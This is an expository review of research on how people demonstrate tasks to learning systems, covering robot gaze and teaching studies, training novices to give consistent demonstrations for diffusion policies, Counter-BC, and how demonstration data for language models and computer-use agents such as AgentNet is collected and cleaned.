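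The robot's gaze changed people's demonstrations while they were giving them. For some people, the robot followed the object with its eyes or looked ahead to where it would end up. For others, it looked around at random, with timings based on those of small children, or stared at one point. People's first demonstrations were longer when the robot followed the object or looked ahead than when it stared at one point (9.0 seconds on average, compared with 6.7), and their hands moved more slowly (0.24 metres per second, compared with 0.32).

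But demonstrations with the random gaze lasted 8.9 seconds, and the researchers detected no difference in speed between the random and attentive gazes. People therefore seem to have responded more to the robot looking around than to it appearing to follow what they were doing. The gaze had no detectable effect on how large or rounded their movements were, or on how much they paused.

Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, say the robot in this experiment created an illusion of learning. They reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots and classified each by how often the robot updated what it had learned: never, once after all the teaching, after each episode, or continuously. They compared this with how often the robot appeared to the teacher to be learning. When a robot only appears to learn, people may exaggerate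 their movements and adjust their timing for it without improving anything it does later.

When a robot learns only after the teaching is over, the teacher can't see what it still doesn't know and often repeats similar demonstrations. Dallas and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Hou and colleagues that compared this kind of teaching with teaching a learner that asked for examples as it went along. People who gave all their demonstrations up front produced more redundant ones, took longer and reported a higher mental workload. But a learner that asks for examples also helps to choose them, so the teacher's better understanding of the learner may not be the main reason for the improvement.

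In an earlier experiment by Hou and colleagues (2023), people taught a robot that learned only after all the demonstrations were finished. In one version, the robot moved to a new position between demonstrations. People who saw it move thought it more important to give varied demonstrations, and the robot performed better. Its movements may have given them the false impression that it was learning from each demonstration as they gave it. A teacher's mistaken idea of the learner can therefore be useful if it leads the teacher to provide what the learner needs.

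The review is only weak evidence for these conclusions. Dallas and colleagues took the studies from one paper's reference list and describe their analysis as preliminary. The studies also differ in their robots, tasks and measures, so the classification can suggest that visible learning improves teaching, but not by how much.

### Whether teachers correct their own mistakes

Teachers can learn from feedback that a learner has misunderstood without learning why. Vollmer and colleagues' participants could see that the robot was ignoring their movements, and they usually tried again, but they gave up after about three demonstrations even though the robot had not improved. The players in the game of shapes and colours had more information, since they watched the learner choose objects in every round. Most demonstrators still kept playing for the highest score, and the teachers who wrote without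 seeing the learner's screen never compensated for what they couldn't see.

Talking with learners doesn't always prevent these misjudgments either. Aboody and colleagues describe a 2004 study by Chi and colleagues in which college students taught younger pupils about blood circulation for up to two hours. The tutors could ask as many questions as they liked, but they still tended to overestimate what the pupils knew and sometimes missed their misconceptions.

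People can adapt when they have useful information about the learner, however. Chen, Palacci and colleagues, in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching*, found in two online experiments with 312 adults that teachers chose examples to suit what learners already knew, and adjusted them in response to the learners. Feedback from the learner also helped the teachers in *What Do You Think I Think?*

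*Causal illusions in the classroom* reports six experiments in which people who often saw students do well wrongly concluded that a new teaching technique was effective. Suppose 80% of students succeed whether or not the teacher uses the technique. A teacher who uses it with ten students will see about eight succeed, and may credit the technique unless they also consider how students do without it. Similarly, someone who always exaggerates their movements and usually sees people learn cannot tell whether the exaggeration helps, so experience alone may not correct a false belief about how to teach.

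Another approach is to tell people which demonstrations their learner needs. In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) developed an algorithm that selects the most informative set of demonstrations and tested it on several navigation tasks. They then used it to write instructions for human teachers, which a user study showed were useful.

People are likely to need such instructions because the best demonstrations for an algorithm may not be the ones that seem clearest to a person. Suppose a robot has to learn how much its owner dislikes mud, and the owner will walk up to three extra steps to avoid a muddy tile. A teacher might choose two obvious cases, avoiding the mud when this takes one extra step and crossing it when the way around takes ten. If the robot assumes the teacher is perfectly efficient, it can infer only that the owner would walk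 somewhere between one and ten extra steps to avoid the mud. If the teacher instead avoids the mud when this takes two extra steps and crosses it when it would take four, the robot can narrow the range to between two and four, although a human observer might find these borderline cases puzzling.

To judge how well someone teaches, researchers also need to decide what makes a good lesson for that learner. In *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Sena and Howard (2019) point out that research on robot arms had largely neglected how to measure and improve people's teaching. They propose a model of learning from demonstration that includes the teacher's understanding of the learner, which lets researchers ask whether a poor lesson came from clumsy movements or from a wrong idea of what the robot needed.

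Researchers can also judge a person's teaching against the demonstrations an algorithm would choose, but the algorithm can be wrong too. Brown and Niekum found that Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm often underestimates how many demonstrations a learner needs. A person who gives more than the algorithm recommends may therefore seem inefficient even when the learner needs the extra demonstrations.

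## Training novices to demonstrate for a robot arm

Someone demonstrating a task to a robot arm chooses a path, a grip and a speed. Many combinations get the task done, so a novice has little reason to suspect that some successful demonstrations teach the robot less well than others. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard tested how much these choices affect how well a robot learns, and whether people can learn to give better demonstrations.

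The researchers began with scripted demonstrations in a simulator, where a robot arm had to grasp an object or insert a peg. Every demonstration completed the task without a collision. In one set, all the demonstrations had the same path, grip angle and timing. Each of the other sets varied one of these and kept the other two constant. The researchers generated four versions of each set, with 30 demonstrations per version, then trained a policy on each version and tested each policy ten times.

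| Demonstrations | Grasping succeeded | Insertion succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Path varied | 10% | 12.5% |
| Grip angle varied | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Timing varied | 2.5% | 0% |

In grasping, 87.5% is 35 successes in 40 attempts, and 2.5% is one success. Variation that did not affect the demonstrator's own success almost completely prevented the robot from learning. However, the researchers chose sets of 30 demonstrations because this was the smallest number that reliably gave good results with their robot, so a robot with several hundred demonstrations might cope better with the same variation.

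### How a diffusion policy learns

The robot's policy was a diffusion policy, a neural network that does behaviour cloning by learning to remove noise. During training, the computer takes a recorded sequence of actions and adds random noise to it. The network then estimates the noise, using the noisy sequence and what the robot could see at the time. Training adjusts the network to minimise

average of (noise added − network's estimate of the noise)²

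To act, the robot starts with a sequence of random numbers and removes the estimated noise in several steps, leaving a movement that resembles the demonstrations. The network in this study used the five most recent observations, each a set of 2,000 coloured points in space, and predicted 20 actions at a time. The robot then planned again from its new position.

A diffusion policy can handle some variety in the demonstrations. If half of them passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that predicted the average action would steer into the obstacle. A diffusion policy starts from different random numbers each time, so it can settle on either route.

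Sun and colleagues don't establish why variation still did so much harm, but the small number of demonstrations is probably part of the reason. A network trained on 30 demonstrations of one path has 30 examples of what to do near each point on it. If the demonstrations are spread over ten paths, the network has three examples near each point, and a small error can take the arm somewhere no demonstration covered.

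Another likely reason is that the robot plans many times during one movement, and successive plans can resemble different demonstrations. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) provides evidence for this. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team measured how abruptly a robot's velocity changed when it switched from one planned sequence to the next. The change averaged 36% of the previous velocity when the robot had learned from clean demonstrations, 58% when a fifth of the demonstrations contained pauses and detours, and 78% when four-fifths did. The team suggests that such demonstrations pair the same situation with conflicting actions, so the robot's plans agree less with one another.

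### Teaching people to be consistent

For the human study, Sun and colleagues recruited 20 people who knew nothing about robotics and randomly assigned ten to training and ten to a control group. Everyone wore a headset that displayed a virtual robot arm. They moved real objects by hand while keeping their fingertips aligned with the virtual gripper, and a computer converted their movements into actions for a real arm.

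Everyone first gave 30 demonstrations of lifting a prism and 30 of lifting a cube. They then practised on the prism 90 times. During practice, the headset showed the training group three cues:

- a tube around the recommended path, which was green while the hand stayed inside it and red when it strayed
- coloured areas on the object that marked where to grip it, with a warning if the gripper tilted more than 15 degrees from vertical
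- a bar that turned red when the hand moved at more than twice a reference speed

The control group practised without cues. Afterwards, everyone gave new demonstrations without cues, and the researchers trained a separate policy on each person's 30 demonstrations of each task. The table gives the real robot's average success in ten attempts per person.

| Task | Trained, before | Trained, after | Control, before | Control, after |
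|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting the prism | 14% | 75% | 17% | 15% |
| Lifting the cube | 22% | 91% | 22% | 25% |
| Placing two objects in a bowl in order | – | 55% | – | 0% |

The reported test statistics are the highest possible for two groups of ten, so every trained participant improved more than every control participant with both the prism and the cube. In the task with two objects, every trained participant's robot did better than every control participant's. Nobody had practised with the cube, and the task with two objects was new, so the trained participants had learned more than how to lift one prism.

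The trained group's demonstrations also became more alike. With the prism, the typical spread between their paths fell from about 7 centimetres to under 3, and the typical difference in grip angle fell from 19 degrees to 4. The control group's paths and grips remained as varied as before. They learned nothing that helped the robot from ninety repetitions without feedback, perhaps because all their demonstrations already worked and they saw no reason to change.

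Consistency may not explain the whole improvement. Experts had designed the recommended path and grip, so the trained participants might have learned a better movement as well as a more consistent one. The study also had no group that was only told to repeat the same movement every time. If that instruction worked nearly as well, most of the equipment would be unnecessary.

Another ten novices used an existing headset system, ARCap, which warns people when they move too fast, risk a collision or attempt something the robot can't do. They received warnings throughout, including while recording the final demonstrations, but their robots succeeded in only 20% of attempts with the prism, 27% with the cube and none with the two objects. The warnings help people avoid movements the robot can't make, but don't cover whether they grip an object the same way each time. Because the two systems differ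 in both the help they give and when they give it, the comparison can't show whether people learn better when the help stops before recording.

Designers can also change what novices see while they control a robot remotely. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) tested displays that showed the robot's hand as a set of points, which hid less of the scene. With one of these displays, novices turned the hand and moved its fingers less than with the ordinary display, though still more than experts did. Only six novices used each display, so this is weak evidence.

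### Two months later

The same 20 people returned about two months later and demonstrated new tasks without cues or further practice. In one task, they had to reach around an obstacle, with 30 demonstrations on each side. The trained group's robots succeeded in 48.5% of attempts, compared with 24.5% for the control group's. Both groups' robots used both routes, and the trained group's were more successful on each.

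Consistent demonstrations can therefore show more than one solution. The robots could learn two routes from the same data, and they learned them better from people who followed each route consistently. The robots still failed about half the time.

In the other task, everyone demonstrated how to pick up five kinds of fruit. The trained group's robots succeeded in an average of 84.6% of attempts and the control group's in 45.6%. Strawberries were the hardest for both groups, with success rates of 72% and 32%.

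No expert had laid out a path for these tasks, so the trained participants must have remembered something more general than the original movement. They may have remembered the value of repeating themselves, or a particular habit such as keeping the gripper vertical. Either would be useful, but only the first would likely help with a task that needs a different grip.

### Trained demonstrators and people who are showing

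The study compares trained with untrained demonstrators. Both groups made demonstrations for a robot, on equipment that displayed a robot arm and recorded their movements for it, so the study does not compare showing with doing. The paper does not report what the researchers told participants about how the robot would learn. We therefore can't tell whether the untrained participants exaggerated or varied anything to make the task clear, or would have moved just as irregularly without a learner. If they did vary their movements on purpose, the training would have taught participants to stop.

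Other studies of robot teaching report their instructions, but they also lack a comparison group that only did the task. In *Consistency Matters*, Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people to imagine that they had brought a robot home and wanted to teach it. They told participants that the robot would imitate them, so their demonstrations should be as natural as possible. Participants knew a learner would use their movements, but the instruction discouraged the slow, exaggerated style that people often use to show a task.

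### Consistency in ordinary demonstrations

Sakr and colleagues wanted to predict, before training a robot, how well it would learn. Their 24 participants guided a robot's arm by hand around a box to press nine buttons. In another experiment, 30 people guided an arm to move a bottle under an obstacle without spilling the liquid.

The researchers measured properties such as the path's length and jerkiness, and calculated how much each varied across a person's demonstrations. An algorithm then sorted each person's set into a consistent or an inconsistent group, without any information about what the robot had learned from it.

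With consistent sets of demonstrations, the robot succeeded at pressing buttons 76% of the time, compared with 24% with inconsistent sets. On the bottle task, where the score also took smoothness into account, it scored 79% with consistent sets and 25% with inconsistent ones. The difference remained when the buttons and bottle were in new places, at 63% against 22% for the buttons and 81% against 49% for the bottle.

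The inconsistent demonstrations were also longer and jerkier, so part of the difference may come from clumsiness rather than inconsistency. Sun and colleagues' simulation is better evidence on this point, because they could vary the demonstrations on purpose while making sure every one worked. Length and jerkiness are not reliable signs of quality by themselves. According to *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026), their relationship to quality varies by task and dataset.

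Practice without cues did make people more consistent in Sakr and colleagues' experiments. This may be because a robot arm is awkward to guide at first, so people notice themselves improving. Sun and colleagues' participants, by contrast, moved objects with their own hands, which they could already do well.

### Variety that helps a robot

If consistency were all that mattered, the ideal set of demonstrations would be one recording copied 30 times. That robot would know what to do along a single path and nowhere else. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, therefore measured two properties separately. State diversity is how widely the demonstrations range over different situations. Action variance is how much the demonstrator's actions differ in similar situations:

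action variance = average of (action taken − average action in the most similar situations)²

Diverse situations and low action variance both tend to help a robot learn. Li and colleagues compared three methods of demonstrating: guiding the arm by hand, controlling it with a virtual-reality controller, and using a device like a joystick. One person practised all three equally and gave 100 demonstrations of each task with each method.

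Guiding the arm by hand gave the lowest action variance and the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass. It worked less well for pressing a sanitiser pump, because the computer had recorded only the arm's positions, and replaying them did not reproduce the force of the push. The researchers had to add a correction, which made the recorded actions jerky.

The other two methods covered more situations. Policies trained on a mix of demonstrations from hand guidance and the virtual-reality controller did an average of 20% better than those trained on either alone. The gain was small where one method alone already worked well. With the glass, a policy trained on 100 mixed demonstrations succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 70% for one trained on 100 hand-guided demonstrations.

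The distinction between situations and actions helps explain why variety can help one learner and hurt another. People who show which coloured tiles are safe visit more places, which could help both behaviour cloning and a learner that infers rewards. But if they return to the same tile and do something different each time, they increase the action variance.

### What behaviour cloning would do with a loop

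Suppose a player walks from a blue tile to an orange one, turns back to blue, returns to orange and then heads for the goal. A learner that infers rewards can use the extra visits as evidence about those rewards, but a behaviour-cloning algorithm only learns to copy the player's action in each situation. The player turned back from the orange tile once and moved on once, so a clone whose only input is its current position will turn back from that tile half the time.

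| Times the demonstrator turned back | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the clone turns back on each visit | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Chance that it never turns back | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| Chance that it turns back more than twice as often as the demonstrator | 13% | 13% | 13% |

On average, the clone turns back as many times as the demonstrator did, but it can't count its turns, so some of its routes contain no loop and others contain far too many. If the clone always takes the most common action instead of choosing at random, two loops in the demonstration are enough to trap it, because turning back is then the most common action on the orange tile. If the clone controls an arm and averages a movement to the left with an equal one to the right, the arm stops.

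These are consequences of a simplified model, not experimental results, and a more capable clone would do better. If it remembered its whole route, it could learn to loop exactly once, though even one loop is useless when nobody is watching. Sun and colleagues' diffusion policy uses only a few recent observations, which would probably show which way the arm was moving but not how many loops it had completed.

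*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* describes a related experiment in which the team trained π0.5, a general-purpose robot model, to move one block with each arm. Each version of the model learned from 100 demonstrations, some of which contained pauses and detours that made the path about a third longer. The detours resembled an operator's clumsy corrections and weren't meant to teach anything, but behaviour cloning can't distinguish them from movements that were.

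| Demonstrations with detours | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average path in the demonstrations | 0.83 m | 0.88 m | 0.97 m | 1.04 m |
| Average path of the robot | 0.94 m | 0.97 m | 1.06 m | 1.13 m |
| Time the robot took | 25.3 s | 28.6 s | 29.5 s | 32.6 s |

The robot kept the detours but smoothed the movements, reproducing about 90% of the extra distance and only 45% of the extra jerkiness. When the demonstrations had the most detours, it took 29% longer to finish. The experiment did not include the kind of loops people make on coloured tiles, but given these results, a robot trained this way would probably copy at least some of them.

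### A detour worth copying

The same team found that an extra movement can help a cloned policy if it changes what the robot sees. The robot had to use its nearer arm to pick up a block that lay outside the camera's view. In some demonstrations, the operator knew where the block was and reached for it directly. In others, the operator made the robot lean over and look before choosing an arm.

After the direct demonstrations, the robot chose the correct arm about half the time, no better than chance. After demonstrations that included a look, it chose correctly in all 30 attempts. It also picked up and placed the block in 60% of attempts, compared with 33% to 40% after the direct demonstrations.

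An operator who already knows where the block is has no reason to lean over except to help the robot. Leaning over works as a lesson for behaviour cloning because the robot itself needs to make the same movement every time. By contrast, stepping onto a blue tile shows an observer that blue is safe, but a robot that already had this information would not need to repeat the step.

When a robot's policy is trained by behavior cloning, demonstrators have to show everything the robot should do and leave out anything meant only as explanation, including the deliberate mistakes that people make when they teach other people.

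### Inferring what the demonstrator meant

Instead of training the teacher, engineers can also change the learner. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, start from the assumption that a person has a simple policy in mind and makes errors while demonstrating it:

demonstrated action = intended action + error

Ordinary behaviour cloning copies the person's errors along with the actions they intended. Sagheb and Losey's method, Counter-BC, also considers every action within a set distance of the demonstrated one. The policy is penalised least when it confidently chooses a single action within this range, whether or not the person took that action. Since a neural network tends to give similar answers in similar situations, letting it choose nearby actions leads it towards a simpler policy that explains all the demonstrations reasonably well.

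In one test, 20 people each spent two minutes using a joystick to make a robot arm play air hockey. The researchers had told them to do their best to teach the robot but said they didn't need to be perfect. They sometimes missed the puck or hit it off-centre. A robot trained with Counter-BC on samples of this data hit the puck more effectively than robots trained with ordinary behaviour cloning or either of two other methods designed for imperfect demonstrations.

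If engineers set the distance to zero, the method is identical to ordinary behaviour cloning. If they set it too large, the policy leaves out details the person intended and can do worse than ordinary cloning. On a scale where the strongest action has a size of 1, Sagheb and Losey recommend a distance between 0.2 and 0.5, with higher values for less skilled teachers.

Like a pragmatic learner, Counter-BC estimates what the demonstrator meant, but it treats a departure from the simplest policy as an error to remove, even when it could be a message. This matters little if the person is struggling with a joystick, but a lot if they have raised their hand unusually high to draw attention to a step.

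Counter-BC would probably not remove a loop either. If a person moves left at full speed from one place and later moves right at full speed from the same place, the two actions are 2 units apart. With the recommended distances, no single action is within range of both, so the policy still has to represent two conflicting movements. The ranges first meet at a distance of 1, where the only action they share is standing still. A robot trained this way might therefore copy the loop but smooth away a slightly exaggerated movement, which could have been the most informative part of the lesson for a human.

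## Recorded work and purpose-made demonstrations in AI training

Experimenters know who was showing and who was doing because they gave the instructions. Organisations that collect demonstrations to train AI models also give instructions, which are often the best evidence of what contributors were trying to do.

### Answers written for a language model

A language model first learns to continue text and is later trained to answer requests. Part of this later stage, called fine-tuning, is behaviour cloning on pairs of requests and good answers. An early example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, introduced in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). According to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 people through Upwork and Scale AI, trained them for the project and gave them detailed instructions. These workers wrote "demonstrations"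 of the desired behaviour for about 13,000 prompts. Some of them later evaluated the finished models, so they very probably knew what their answers were for.

These people were showing, in the sense that their answers served only as demonstrations. But they had little reason to exaggerate or add anything, because the model was meant to write answers just like theirs.

*The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) describes more recent practice in a Polish government project. Hired annotators wrote or adapted about 38,000 of the examples used for fine-tuning, roughly half the total. Only about 2% of the human-written collection was step-by-step reasoning, so explaining how to reach an answer was a small part of the work. The annotators also had to learn the style in which language models answer, which has become a distinct variety of language, and to demonstrate what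 a model should write even where they would have written something else themselves.

The project also provides an informal comparison between ordinary text and text written to teach. Before fine-tuning, the models had been trained on style guides and many real Polish emails, whose writers only wanted to reach the recipient. Polish style requires a lower-case letter after a greeting that ends in a comma, and no comma between the closing phrase and the signature, but people often ignore these rules. Early fine-tuned models switched between the correct and incorrect forms. Fewer than 100 carefully written examples were enough to make them follow the rules.

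This doesn't establish that the new emails worked better because they were written for a learner. They were also more correct than the real ones, and they came later in training, paired with the kind of request the models would have to answer. A hundred well-written emails from somebody's outbox might have worked equally well.

Some of the project's examples came from conversations with early versions of the models. The team checked and improved the models' answers, so they could see what the learner got wrong, which is not possible for someone who records every demonstration before training begins.

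### Recordings of people using computers

An agent that operates a computer has to learn where to click and what to type, which people rarely write down. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore collected AgentNet, a set of 22,625 recorded tasks averaging 18.6 steps each. Their software ran in the background on contributors' own computers and recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard.

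XLANG Lab's researchers wanted natural behaviour. Their guide for contributors, *Annotation Pipeline*, asked people to use their computers "as normal" but to avoid actions unrelated to the task. Contributors could choose their own tasks, and *What tasks can we annotate?* suggested everyday ones such as arranging a Zoom meeting. It also allowed them to use a familiar application for 15 minutes or longer and divide the recording into tasks afterwards. Contributors who did this used the computer as usual and decided only later what the recording would demonstrate.

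It is unclear whether contributors knew that a model would learn from them. AgentNet's page for workers on Prolific, a website for paid online studies, describes software that collects data "while you work on your computer tasks". The page lists pay of £2 for a first task and another £1.50 for good quality. Neither this page nor the guide mentions training a model, but the consent form contributors signed about the data collection may have explained this.

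Contributors did have to teach in words, because after each recording they wrote a description from which another person could understand and repeat the task. The guide gives "Make some changes to the website" as an example of a description that is too vague, and a click-by-click account as one that is too detailed. So contributors described the task with a human learner in mind, rather than an AI model.

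For *CUA-Suite*, Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked experts to design tasks they would perform at work, then recorded about 10,000 of these tasks in 87 applications. The recordings total about 55 hours, an average of 20 seconds per task, which leaves little time to add anything that would make a step clearer.

Meta tried to record work that its employees were doing anyway. In April 2026, it announced that it would log their keystrokes and mouse clicks because its models needed "real examples of how people actually use" computers. More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the logging, and Meta then let staff pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). In late June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*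 that Meta would pause the programme. By September, Meta had suspended it after the protests and an internal leak of the data, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

These employees knew that a model would learn from them but had no particular reason to teach it. If they paused the logging whenever they did something private or embarrassing, the data would contain less of this than their real work did. People who know that a learner is watching may hide parts of a task as well as emphasise others.

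### What cleaning a recording removes

XLANG Lab also asked contributors to review their recordings and delete any action that someone repeating the task could leave out. A contributor who had opened a second menu to show its contents, or deliberately made a mistake and undone it, would have to delete those actions.

For behaviour cloning, this mostly helps, because the model might otherwise learn to open the second menu every time. But the rule could also remove steps that the model needs. Someone repeating a task already knows which folder contains the file, so looking through the folders seems unnecessary, but an agent on an unfamiliar computer has to look, just as the robot had to lean over to find a block outside its camera's view.

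Wang and colleagues tolerate more errors in their recordings. They argue that earlier projects limited their models by demanding perfect recordings, since a model trained without examples of mistakes can't learn to detect and correct them. They used a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to find incorrect or redundant steps by comparing the screen before and after each action. The agent does not learn to perform these steps, but the written reasoning for later steps can refer to them. A step that a contributor had repeated for emphasis would probably count as redundant.

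The processing software also keeps only the start and end of each mouse movement, and merges consecutive scrolls or key presses. If a contributor circled a button with the cursor to draw attention to it, little or nothing of the gesture would remain. Nayak and colleagues keep uncut video and the full path of the cursor, so other researchers could look for such gestures in that data.

Wang and colleagues also pair each click with a screenshot taken before the mouse began to move towards its target. Otherwise the cursor might already be on the right button, and the model could learn to click wherever the cursor was. A movement that reveals its goal early helps a human observer, but an agent working alone can't rely on that cue because nobody moves the cursor for it.

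Developers often keep only successful recordings, which can make demonstrations misleading. The jumper tiles, for example, work 75% of the time if they are strong and 25% if they are weak. If developers keep only recordings in which every jump works, strong and weak jumpers look the same. A learner that counts successes without correcting for the filter will put the probability that the jumpers are strong at 75% after one jump and 96% after three, even if they are weak. The filter also removes every failed jump, including those that would have shown how confident the player was in the jumpers.

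Preferring short recordings would remove repetition, such as a second step on a blue tile to confirm that blue is safe, and preferring fast ones would remove pauses and slow movements. For AgentNet, by contrast, contributors were supposed to choose tasks with more than 15 steps, and the researchers rejected any with fewer than five. This favours complicated tasks, but not necessarily clear demonstrations of them.

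### What ordinary work leaves out

If contributors were only doing their tasks, their recordings contain little teaching for cleaning to remove. But they also lack things a teacher might have added. For example, a person who knows a program well rarely opens the wrong menu, so a recording of them may not show how to get back from that mistake.

Recordings of actions also don't include the reasons for them. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on the actions alone, it completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test for computer-use agents. They then had a language model write reasoning for each step, covering what had changed on the screen, whether the last action had worked and what to do next. In a separate comparison using a small model, the success rate was 15.3% with this detailed reasoning and 11.5% with shorter reasoning.

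These written reasons are guesses about what a stranger was thinking. The language model was given the task's goal, the screen and the recorded action, and had to explain the action as a step towards the goal. Like a literal learner, it could not represent a step that someone took to teach. Recording a task cost about 90 cents. Generating its reasoning cost about 60 cents, probably less than contributors would have charged to explain some 18 steps.

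*UI-Mate* (2026) describes an agent that consults a demonstration while it works. In one version, a person records a related task, and a language model adds the intention behind each action and divides the recording into subtasks. The agent receives the goals of these subtasks but not the exact clicks, because its own screen may look different. This resembles the coloured-tile game, in which the partner had to use the lesson on a new grid. A demonstrator who knew how the recording would be used might have a reason to include a subtask that mattered only for the agent's version of the task. The processing might preserve that subtask better than it would a slow or exaggerated movement.

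A recording also omits the acceptable options that the person didn't take. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis illustrate this with a vehicle at a crossroads. An imitation learner receives only the expert's right turn. A learner trained to copy another neural network can receive that network's probabilities for both directions, such as 80% for right and 20% for left, which suggests that turning left might also be reasonable.

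The same gap causes problems when researchers test agents. Someone can reopen a closed browser tab with a keyboard shortcut or through the history menu, but a recording contains only one of these, so a test based on it would wrongly reject the other. Wang and colleagues therefore added other valid actions by hand to each step in a benchmark of 100 AgentNet tasks. Pęzik and colleagues had annotators rate or rank several answers to the same prompt, which provides a different kind of information about alternatives.

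### How the equipment changes where people look

People who record demonstrations for robots often have to work through a device that limits their movements or their view. Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, tested whether this changes where they look. Sixteen people picked up a fork or spoon and put it in a cup or on a knife rest. Eight of them compared four ways of doing this:

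- with their own hands, while wearing glasses that recorded first-person video and eye movements
- with a robot's gripper held in the hand
- with a robot arm that they moved directly
- with one arm that controlled another arm some distance away

The other eight always used their own hands, but saw the scene directly, through a headset from their own viewpoint, or through a headset from above.

The researchers calculated how often a person's gaze was closer, on average, to the relevant object than to the hand or gripper. People controlling a distant arm looked at the objects less than people using their own hands did, and looked at the gripper more. The difference was significant when they placed an object, for example. They probably had to watch the gripper because they couldn't feel where it was. People also looked at the objects less when they saw the scene from above than when they saw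 it through a headset from their own viewpoint.

The researchers later told everyone to look at the relevant objects and had them repeat the task. The instruction shifted both groups' gaze towards the objects, so a simple instruction can partly counteract the effect of the equipment. It also increased the workload that the headset group reported.

The researchers then tested whether these differences affect a robot's performance. They trained diffusion policies on the same recorded movements, but weighted parts of the image according to where people using each device would probably have looked. They also trained one policy without gaze data. The table shows success rates over 16 attempts, with the original objects and with distracting objects added.

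| Source of gaze data | Picking up | Placing | Picking up, with distractions | Placing, with distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 94% | 19% | 38% |
| Own hands | 75% | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Hand-held gripper | 75% | 31% | 75% | 19% |
| Arm moved directly | 38% | 63% | 31% | 50% |
| Distant arm | 0% | 19% | 0% | 19% |

Gaze recorded during ordinary movement helped the robot, while gaze from people controlling a distant arm made it perform much worse than it did with no gaze data. Differences in how well people moved with each device can't explain this, because all the policies learned from the same movements. How much people looked at the objects can't fully explain the results either. Gaze data from the hand-held gripper worked very badly for placing, even though the researchers found no significant difference between people's gaze with the gripper and with their own hands.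 Some gaze patterns may have been harder for the computer to predict.

Nobody in this study was assigned to show or to do, but it reveals a problem with identifying showing in robot data. A person might look at the gripper for a long time to direct a learner's attention, or because they couldn't feel what the gripper was doing.

### Testing showing against doing

Wang and colleagues did not ask some contributors to teach and others only to complete tasks, so AgentNet can't show which kind of recording trains a better agent. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to three groups that do the same computer tasks. The first group would earn a bonus for each task they finished. The second would earn the same bonus and know that a model would learn from the recordings, but would not be asked to teach it. The third would earn a bonus based on how well the model later performed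 different tasks in the same software. The second group is included because people may change their behaviour when they know about a learner, even if nobody asks them to teach.

The researchers would then train the same model separately on each group's recordings. People who are showing tend to take more steps, so one comparison should use equal numbers of recordings and another equal numbers of steps. Training several models on different samples of contributors would reduce the chance that a few unusual people determine the result. The researchers should also train models both on the full recordings and on recordings with the unnecessary steps deleted, as is usual, to find out whether the deletion removes anything useful.

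On the recorded tasks, behaviour cloning would probably work best with the first group, whose recordings should contain the fewest detours. On new tasks, the third group's recordings might be more useful if people open more menus when teaching and so cover more situations. A similar experiment on written answers could compare emails people had actually sent with emails they wrote to teach a model. Editors would first have to correct both sets to the same standard, so that better punctuation couldn't explain any remaining difference.
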